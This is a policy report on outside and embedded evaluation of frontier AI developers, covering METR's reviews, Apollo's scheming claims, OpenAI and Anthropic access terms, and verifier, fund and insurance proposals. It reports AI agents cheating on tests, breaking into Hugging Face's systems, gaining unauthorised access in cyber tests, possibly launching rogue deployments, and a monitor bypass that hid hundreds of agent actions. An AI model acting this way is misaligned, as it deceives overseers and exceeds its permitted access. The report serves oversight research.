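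METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. This is consistent with METR's agreement, two months earlier, that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because starting a small rogue deployment falls far short of causing a catastrophe. METR avoided comparing the companies, so readers cannot tell from the report which of them had assessed its own models well.

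OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol model and a version with fewer restrictions, along with access to the model's raw reasoning and updated answers to a safety questionnaire. METR still could not reliably measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model can complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in this way, by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden methods.

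The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating. If cheating counted as failure, the time horizon was about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counted as success, the estimate was over 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. When METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

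METR still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. That may well be right, but it gives readers little independent confirmation because OpenAI supplied those scores.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had itself detected and reported misbehaviour similar to the cheating, since a company that catches minor misconduct would probably notice worse. But METR warned that it might worry more about a future model that seemed better behaved, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. It thought pre-release tests could not rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

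### Investigating what went wrong

METR also led the outside investigation into how OpenAI's agents behaved when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI initially gave the three investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The investigators reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how a test was being scored.

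The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. This matters most for the findings about motive, which depend on interpreting what the agents wrote. The investigators could describe much of what had happened, but a longer investigation might explain it differently.

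Anthropic found a mistake in its own search for incidents while preparing for an outside investigation by METR. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by using AI to search roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

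### Too little time before release

The more informative reviews took weeks or months, compared with SecureBio's four days with Astra. METR worked on Anthropic's February report from 6 March to 27 April, when the model was already in public use. The six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case spent about four months of working time between them, or roughly 80 working days, so a team would need about 20 people working full time to review it as thoroughly in four days. SecureBio was doing a different job, testing a model in one field.

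Testers who stop early are more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to find one that isn't there. A rushed test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to release, though a dangerous finding is still useful.

The reviewers of DeepMind's case expected developers under commercial pressure to want faster reviews, and left open whether that was possible. Involving outside reviewers earlier in development could save time later. But a model can change before release, so the reviewers would have to repeat at least some of their work on the final version.

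### What the companies could block

The companies had different powers over what METR published.

| METR's work | Company's power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February report, automated R&D | Veto the review or redact it | No redactions |
| Anthropic's August report, misalignment | Veto the review or redact it | No redactions, but minor changes after Anthropic's comments |
| Pace of AI research at Anthropic, October | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
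| *Frontier Risk Report* | Redact non-public information about itself | METR contested few redactions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Approve METR's post | No changes to METR's conclusions |

Anthropic removed a great deal from the review it could only redact, but nothing when it had the power to veto a whole review. This is probably because of what METR had seen. Much of the evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was about how Anthropic was speeding up its research, and the company did not want competitors to learn from it. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are but have to trust METR's judgement about what was left out.

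The unused vetoes offer limited reassurance, because a review that a company had blocked would not appear in the table. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that it was reviewing the February report, so people would have noticed if no review had followed. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the GPT-5.6 Sol post only for confidential information, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI says it reviews assessors' publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. In contract excerpts it published in 2025, its confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the work assessors produce with them. Under those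 terms, an assessor who found a serious danger before release could not warn the public without OpenAI's permission.

### Wrong conclusions and weak arguments

None of these reviewers showed that a developer's overall conclusion about catastrophic risk was wrong. METR came closest with Anthropic's research threshold, but still thought the risk was low. The developers may have been right each time. But the reviewers were also much better placed to find a flaw in an argument than to prove that a model was dangerous, which would have taken more testing than most of them could do.

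The reviewers more often found that the developer had not justified its conclusion. METR found this in the February survey, and the DeepMind reviewers reached a similar verdict without settling whether Gemini was safe. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the main measurement failed, so METR had to rely on other evidence.

In its review of the February report, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. The review therefore gave no reason to stop Opus 4.6 if critics bear the burden of proof, but it was a reason to send the report back if the developer does.

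## Evaluators working inside the developer

Outside reviewers have learned the most when companies let them see things they do not publish, such as unreleased models or the answers behind a staff survey. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to make this kind of access routine by having evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow and promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders with this kind of continuing access are usually called embedded evaluators.

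### What tests of a finished model miss

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, the saved copy of a model that the developer is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three problems with testing only this copy. First, some of the worst harms could happen long before release, while the company is using the model internally. For example, the model could tamper with the training of its successor. Second, other risks depend as much on the company as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers everywhere the model runs and what staff do when they see something worrying. Third, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

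Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during development, so a test of the finished model would have come too late. An embedded evaluator might not have prevented it either. The later investigators knew what they were looking for and still needed AI agents to get through the records, and someone reading a sample of logs in early July could easily have missed the attack. Apollo also had a stake in the argument, since it wrote that it had been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator.

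In September 2026, METR was working as both an internal and an external evaluator, which allows a comparison. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had 10 business days to test the model remotely on five tasks. It wanted to know whether using the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Five tasks can provide some evidence on the first question, but the second is about the company, and a tester with access only to the model can do little more than guess. METR did not try to establish whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds or whether the model had particular alignment properties. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.

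METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to study how much the company's progress had sped up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had already reported, in the system card for Haiku 5.5, that its progress had become 1.7 times as fast. METR's estimate was higher, at about twice as fast, because it included newer, unreleased models. The difference is small compared with METR's margin of error. But the unreleased models were also the ones behind the productivity gains that staff reported, and an outsider who waited for a launch could not have tested them.

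The same applies to the hypothetical release, in which a model failed 10 attempts at a network attack. Someone inside the company might find that an earlier checkpoint had completed the attack twice, before further training taught the model to refuse such tasks. A determined customer could probably still bring out that ability, so the 10 failures would be much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed.

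### Apollo's four claims

An evaluator with a staff pass could spend months reading without reaching a conclusion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore proposes that the developer state its safety claims, and that the evaluator try to verify or falsify each one and report the result publicly. The proposal covers a single danger, loss of control through scheming. A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely:

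1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attacks, suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model did reason about subversion, the developer would detect it.

Subversion here means an attempt to undermine the methods that keep the model, or its successors, aligned and under control.

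Each claim needs different evidence. An assessor has to study the training run to check the first. A post in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* lists the material: intermediate checkpoints, the tasks the model attempted, the reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Suppose a grader gave full marks to a model that had switched off a log to finish its task sooner. Training would have taught the model that interfering with oversight is rewarded, even if the final model never did this in a test.

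Checking the second claim is closest to ordinary testing. Checking the third requires a search through records of internal use. A single real attempt would refute the claim, but finding none doesn't prove it, because the search may have missed one, as Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity transcripts did.

The value of a clean record depends on the fourth claim, because a developer whose monitors cannot detect subversion has little reason to believe that none took place. An assessor can test the monitors directly by planting bad behaviour to see whether they flag it, or by looking for ways around them. METR and Redwood Research looked for ways around OpenAI's monitors in the summer of 2026 and found one that let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. It would make sense to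 check the fourth claim before relying on the third.

Apollo's method requires a developer to make claims that could turn out to be false, and it gives readers a separate verdict on each. But the evaluator checks only the claims on the list, and these four do not cover what customers might do with a model. In the invented release, all four could be true of a model that would readily help a stranger break into a company's network. A safety case for release would also need claims about misuse, and someone to check them. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

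### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October, after hard bargaining. Earlier that week, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October, METR had published what it wanted, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

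OpenAI announced its pilots with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi quotes the terms at length.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six METR employees | Six from Apollo; OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends |
| Duration | Meant to be continuing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | A defined topic for each organisation |
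| Access to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Apollo can talk to pre-approved staff, and must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it |
| Internal messages | Access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No access to Slack, the company's messaging system |
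| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings | Apollo and Transluce will publish reports, but Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute a redaction publicly | Confidential information, and Apollo and Transluce can say how redactions affected their conclusions |

Reuters reports that METR cannot see Anthropic's customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, instead reports that Anthropic can ask METR to remove these three categories of information from its publications. The difference matters most for architecture, because a METR researcher who has seen an unusual design can take it into account even if she can't describe it to readers.

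METR is also the only evaluator with these terms, which belong to the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic could still stop it from publishing its findings on one of the gravest ways customers might misuse Anthropic's models. The company said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

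According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the reason for the scheme is that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators are supposed to see this material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. Anthropic says they need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

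OpenAI's pilots differ considerably. Apollo will examine its own four claims in two stages and publish a report on each. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide training checkpoints, training data, records of how staff intervened during training, and behaviour that its monitors have flagged. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

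Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly provide findings to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make their models safer, but it will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work is useful, but it puts Goodfire closer to the preparer of a safety case than to a reviewer. thezvi also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A developer that might one day buy its assessor has influence over it even if the assessor refuses a fee.

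### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's pilots fall short of Altman's pledge, and the clearest evidence comes from Transluce, one of the assessors. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it expects to see internal information that outside evaluators have not generally had, but calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR about the narrow scopes and the lack of Slack access, and said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI's descriptions are consistent with that. OpenAI promises Apollo and Transluce "researchers who can provide context", but lists only checkpoints and records for METR.

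thezvi raises a more basic objection, which is that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". The largest training run is a sensible place to begin, because it probably produces the most capable model. But OpenAI chose the run, and METR will not learn from it whether something worse happened in another one.

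OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

OpenAI is right that standards for evaluations are unsettled. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton and elsewhere, explains that it is still unclear what makes an evaluation good. But a company doesn't need an industry standard to keep its chief executive's promise. OpenAI also had examples to follow, since Apollo had published its principles in September, METR had published its proposals in October, and Anthropic had announced its terms a month before OpenAI did.

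Protecting secrets is a better defence of the November terms' limits on access. AI companies worry that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, The Straits Times reports, and METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. An evaluator would learn far more about OpenAI's plans from its Slack than from a folder of test results. OpenAI handled this risk more strictly in the summer pilot, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site, and they used company devices that never left the building. With precautions like those, OpenAI could probably show assessors more than the November terms allow, though it could not stop them from remembering what they had read.

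The critics disagree about how much the shortfall matters. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". thezvi also thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating, but is glad that it acted voluntarily and chose credible partners. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. The terms they agree on will help show which critic is closer to the truth. If those terms are much like the present ones, it will be hard to keep calling the pilots a first step.

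### What embedded evaluators can tell the public

Transluce has been unusually open about the conditions it accepted. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a place to work. Transluce can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and it will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go to the committee directly.

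The most serious restriction in Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI is that Transluce cannot publish its results on models used only inside the company, though it will be able to examine at least one. Assessors wanted to work inside developers largely because the danger can begin before release. The Safety and Security Committee, which sits above the research staff, will receive the complete findings, but the public will learn them only if the committee or OpenAI decides to disclose them.

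These terms are still better than those of the summer pilot. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions. Apollo also says that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI could still call such a finding confidential, and readers would then have to rely on Apollo to object.

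No report from the new arrangements was available by mid-November. METR's two reports of 5 November came from separate work that began well before Anthropic's scheme, according to Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish in the post that ETV Bharat reproduces. Transluce was not due to start until early December.

METR acknowledges that in its November work, even after 11 weeks with a great deal of data, both it and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. METR's view of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times, Infobae reports. An assessor with six weeks may have to publish whichever view it holds when the time runs out. Better access can make a report more accurate but also harder to check, because the most informative evidence is often what the company most wants to keep secret, as Anthropic's redactions illustrate.

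### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on.

OpenAI says an investigation found the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement of 9 October, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says the breach went beyond anything in the letter the three had published. It denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

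In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says the company told him, verbally and without examples, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

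Nobody outside the company can tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information it means, who received it or which rule applied. Both accounts could also be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule and be unwelcome for other reasons. Balesni invited OpenAI to put its specific concerns to the three in writing. That might clarify the matter between them, but the public would learn the answer only if one side published it.

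The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR six weeks later, so it has not cut ties altogether. The agreement was narrower than METR had wanted, but no public evidence links this to the dismissals.

### Why assessors need staff to talk

An assessor can request a record only if she knows or suspects that it exists. Employees know which tests their colleagues distrust and which warnings managers dismissed. They "tell you what you're missing," Von Arx said.

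Suppose an engineer at OpenAI notices that part of the monitoring system was off for a weekend. She is not on the approved list, so when she contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with her, and OpenAI learns that she went to an outsider. Apollo can then publish what she said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, which helps readers but doesn't help the engineer.

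Part of this is reasonable, because employees can be mistaken or hold a grudge, and an assessor should not publish a rumour. But OpenAI could deal with that by checking the facts before publication. It doesn't need to know in advance who will talk to Apollo.

The dismissals make this rule more harmful, whoever is right about them. Even if the three did something seriously wrong, OpenAI's other employees can't see what it was. They know that colleagues who worked with METR lost their jobs, and that at least one of them says the company gave his contact with METR as the reason. A cautious employee would conclude that it is safer to say nothing. OpenAI says it forgives good-faith mistakes and encourages critical debate, but debating with colleagues is different from telling an outsider about a failure.

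Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR, which is better. But encouragement doesn't protect them, and an employee there might also wonder how her manager would feel about a damaging report. METR's proposal for private interviews would help at either company, because the employer would not know who had said what.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its scheme to the way regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison holds as far as daily work goes. A resident examiner sees decisions as people make them, rather than what the bank has prepared for a visitor, and can follow up a strange answer the next morning. METR's six employees should have the same advantage.

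American bank examiners work for public agencies and have a legal right to see a bank's records. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and the agency can order it to change its practices. METR, by contrast, is at Anthropic by invitation. Reuters notes that experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers, and OpenAI also approves the individual people Transluce sends. If METR concluded that Anthropic should stop a training run, Anthropic could continue it anyway.

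The small size of the team is another weakness. Jacob Krell, who works for a cybersecurity company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison with banks counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners who rotate. He says six people who receive everything an employee receives will spend most of their time keeping up and will leave some of it unread. He is commenting from outside and gives no figures for the workload. Six people could thoroughly examine a few well-chosen claims, as Apollo's team of the same size intends to do at OpenAI, but they could not supervise the whole company, as the comparison with banks suggests they would.

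METR can publish its findings, whereas a bank examiner's mostly stay confidential between the bank and its supervisor. But the supervisor can act on the examiner's findings without publishing them. METR has no regulator behind it and can put pressure on Anthropic only by persuading other people, so it loses much more when a company redacts its evidence.

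## Having third parties prepare the assessment

An evaluator embedded at the developer still mostly checks claims and tests that the developer wrote. Several proposals would give some of the developer's work to third parties, who might design the tests, run them and write the capability assessment, or write the whole safety case.

### Tests, assessments and whole cases

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, is about the design of tests. In the hypothetical release, an outside designer would choose the simulated network and decide what counts as a completed attack, while the developer's own staff could still run the 10 attempts. The developer could no longer choose the task, but it could still give up on elicitation early.

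Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, want outsiders to do the testing as well. They write in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that independent verification organisations, "not the developers themselves, design and run the tests". Under Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a proposal for American law, developers would still run their own tests, but they would also have to engage at least one qualified outsider to give its own assessment of four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research.

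Nobody appears to have worked out how an outsider would write a whole safety case for a frontier model. Greenblatt's ideal, in which an embedded team writes the report on a company's risks, comes close, but he prefers risk reports to safety cases because they need not argue that a system is safe. Anthropic suggests that a government agency might one day assess threats, capabilities and safeguards together, but covers the idea in only two sentences. A full plan would have to explain, for example, who rewrites the case when engineers change a safeguard a week before launch.

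### Who should design which test

Thurnherr and colleagues compare four arrangements for designing a test: a government institute working alone, a government institute working with hired experts, a third party funded by a grant, and the developer. The memo lists eight criteria for choosing between them, although its abstract gives the number as nine. The table applies the criteria to two tests, the memo's own example and an added one.

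| Criterion | Could the model give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon? | Does the model deliberately do badly when someone tests it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Weapons specialists, some of them in government | Researchers who study deceptive models |
| Secret information | Possibly classified data on weapons | No state secrets, but many company secrets |
| Urgency | High if no adequate test exists | High if other tests depend on the answer |
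| Incentive to prevent harm | Strongest in a public body | Weak in a developer that wants a clean result |
| Access to the model | Extensive | Extensive, including its inner workings and earlier checkpoints |
| Cost | Specialists and secure premises | Computing power and many repeated trials |
| Skill in the method | Getting past safeguards | Detailed knowledge of how this model was trained |
| Ease of checking the test | Hard for anyone without clearance | Moderate: try it on a model trained to hide an ability |

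The memo first uses the criteria to rule out anyone who lacks the necessary skill, clearance, access or money, then compares those who remain by speed and independence. A party with a conflict of interest may still be acceptable if a public body could tell that the party's test did not work.

The memo assigns the weapons test to a government institute because most of the alternatives lack the necessary clearance. The institute would still depend on the developer for extensive access to the model, unless a law required the developer to provide it.

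The developer may be the only party that knows enough to build the test for deliberate underperformance, but it would also benefit if the test found nothing. It could build the test with outside researchers working on its premises, which the memo suggests as a way to give outsiders access without handing over the model. A public body could then try the test on a model with a planted hidden ability. If the test missed that ability, finding nothing on the real model should not reassure anyone.

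Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating how much of this work needs secrecy. A "human uplift" study measures how much a model helps people with a task that could contribute to misuse. In biology, such a study can often rely on published science. The memo proposes that public bodies fund several third parties to design these studies, and perhaps also require developers to produce tests that others can verify. It also suggests requiring developers to register their internal safety tests in advance, so that it would be harder to quietly drop one after a bad result.

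### Licensed verifiers and their customers

Suppose an outside assessor repeats the network test from the invented release and the model completes the attack. The developer then has to add safeguards and postpone the launch. If the developer chose and paid the assessor, it can hire a different one next time. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for governing frontier AI would let developers choose their assessors, though government would set the audit method.

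*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that the government set the outcome it wants, license several private bodies to achieve it, and require every developer to buy the services of one. Jack Clark works at Anthropic. The paper calls these bodies private regulators because they could set requirements and collect fines as well as run tests. A developer could choose its regulator and later switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, since any that failed to deliver the government's outcome could lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to attract investors and engineers who would not work for a government agency.

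The main example is the danger that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would license companies whose methods justify high confidence that determined attacks on a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and re-examine the companies, perhaps often at first.

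An assessor that reports the completed network attack is better off as a licensed verifier than as an ordinary contractor, because the developer must have a verifier. But the developer can still switch to a more lenient one. The honest verifier would then lose a customer immediately, while the lenient one would lose its licence only if the government noticed. In Hadfield and Clark's example of self-driving cars, a government could count accidents and trace them to a lax verifier. With frontier AI, the government can't wait for a series of catastrophes, so it would have to repeat some of the tests or study the verifiers' methods closely.

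The small number of developers makes this worse. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier companies, and suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. If three verifiers shared five developers, each would have one or two customers, and a single unwelcome report could cost a verifier half or all of its income. Hadfield and Clark accept that a competitive market would be hard to sustain with only two or three developers. One of their remedies is to make switching easier, which would help competition but also make it easier to drop an assessor that found a problem. They also argue that a government could oversee five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000 companies, but at the frontier there would be about as many regulators as developers.

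### The dispute over developer-chosen verifiers

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, argues that verifiers would apply the minimum rules and compete on speed and price, as credit rating agencies did before 2008. The penalties for an inaccurate rating came years later and were too small to threaten an agency's survival, while an agency that kept stricter standards lost business immediately. Scholl adds that customers might not push verifiers to be stricter. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire rules because a fire could destroy their investment, but much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people who never bought it.

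He also doubts that governments would punish verifiers harshly enough. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, were fined just $745,000, and governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. A government with only three licensed verifiers would have the same reason to hesitate before closing one.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, also objects to letting developers select and pay the bodies that certify them. According to the essay, the leading proposals would allow this, including the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress.

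Fathom, which welcomes the bill, replies that separate bodies would build the model, test it and set the standard, and that licensing rules would protect the testers' finances and prevent conflicts of interest. The government could also withdraw the licence of a tester whose work, in Fathom's words, "does not hold up in the field". Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law, so that methods can improve as models do.

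Hadfield and Clark also use credit ratings as a warning, but they blame the agencies' failures on the absence of formal government oversight and on their protection from liability. Scholl points out that the government had certified the agencies. Both can be right, since a government can approve a firm and then neglect to supervise it. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether a government would supervise AI verifiers more closely than it supervised rating agencies. Hadfield and Clark admit that their scheme cannot work without the political will to supervise verifiers, and that the government would still need its own technical experts.

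Fathom's reply is weakest for catastrophic risks, because the failure that makes a verifier lose its licence could be the catastrophe itself. Fathom wants verification to be compulsory for these risks, but concedes that a competitive marketplace is better suited to voluntary verification. Letting a developer drop the third party that prepares its safety case is therefore hardest to defend for catastrophic risks, which are what frontier safety cases mainly address.

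### Assigned assessors and pooled money

Scholl objects that randomly assigning evaluators would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. Anthropic's framework describes a form of random assignment that would keep evaluators competing, but for good ratings instead of customers. To prevent what it calls "evaluator shopping", government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assign the highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high.

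A developer could not deny future work to an assigned assessor for reporting the network attack, but it could still retaliate by answering questions slowly or providing a worse version of the model. Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators could publish complaints about a developer's conduct during the review. One of the framework's enforcement options would also let a government agency act if an evaluator had too little time or access. The agency could, for instance, bar the developer from deploying more models until the developer fixed the problem.

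The assessor would depend on the agency's good opinion instead. A government that wanted its AI companies to grow could give strict assessors low marks, and they would stop receiving important assignments. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for each rating would make this easier to detect.

Someone also has to pay the third-party assessors. Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund to which each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On the spending figures they used in 2025, each company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, so five companies would supply $50 million to $250 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would select and pay the assessors, move them to another company after a set period, give them a protected way to report interference, and penalise companies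 that retaliated.

An assessor paid by the fund would still receive its fee after reporting bad news, and could expect further work. But Koivula and Tlaie rely on companies' commitment to the fund, so an angry developer could stop contributing or press the administrators to prefer gentler assessors. One harsh report could reduce the money available to every assessor. A compulsory levy would prevent companies from leaving, just as British nuclear and offshore operators cannot refuse to pay their regulators' charges.

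Random assignment and pooled payment should be used together. Developers who could pick their assessors could still shop for a lenient one, even if a fund paid the fee. If the developer paid an assigned assessor directly, the assessor might have to argue over its bill after an unwelcome report. The experiment that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful combined both measures with re-checks.

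### Insurers as assessors

LawAI's essay proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurer judging the risk has its own money at stake. An assessor who told the insurer about the network attack would be doing the job she was hired to do. The insurer could then raise the premium, demand better safeguards or refuse cover, and a refusal would block the release if the law required insurance. The developer could look for a laxer insurer, but that insurer would have to pay if the model did harm.

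Insurers may also pay for precautions that no single developer would. In a separate post, LawAI gives the example of a neighbourhood, where an insurer that covers most of the houses gains much more from a shared safety measure than any one homeowner does. An insurer of several AI developers might pay for a better test of hacking ability because it would use the test on all its customers' models.

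The proposal is much weaker for the largest losses, because the insurer pays only up to the policy's limit. Suppose the accident in the earlier example, which does $5 trillion of damage, has a 0.1% chance of happening in a given year. The public's expected loss is $5 billion a year. If the developer's policy pays out at most $50 billion, the insurer's expected loss is only $50 million. A $200 million programme of testing and safeguards that removed the danger for a year would reduce the public's expected loss by 25 times the programme's cost, but the insurer would be spending $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million.

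A government could promise to cover all losses above the insurer's policy limit. That would help the victims, but it would give the insurer no stronger reason to look for the danger, because the most it could lose would stay the same. Insurance works better for a hacking incident that costs $1 billion, because that loss falls well within the limit. Some precautions against small attacks would also prevent large ones, so an insurer could still help reduce the risk of catastrophes, but it would have little reason to pay for a test that concerned only the worst outcomes.

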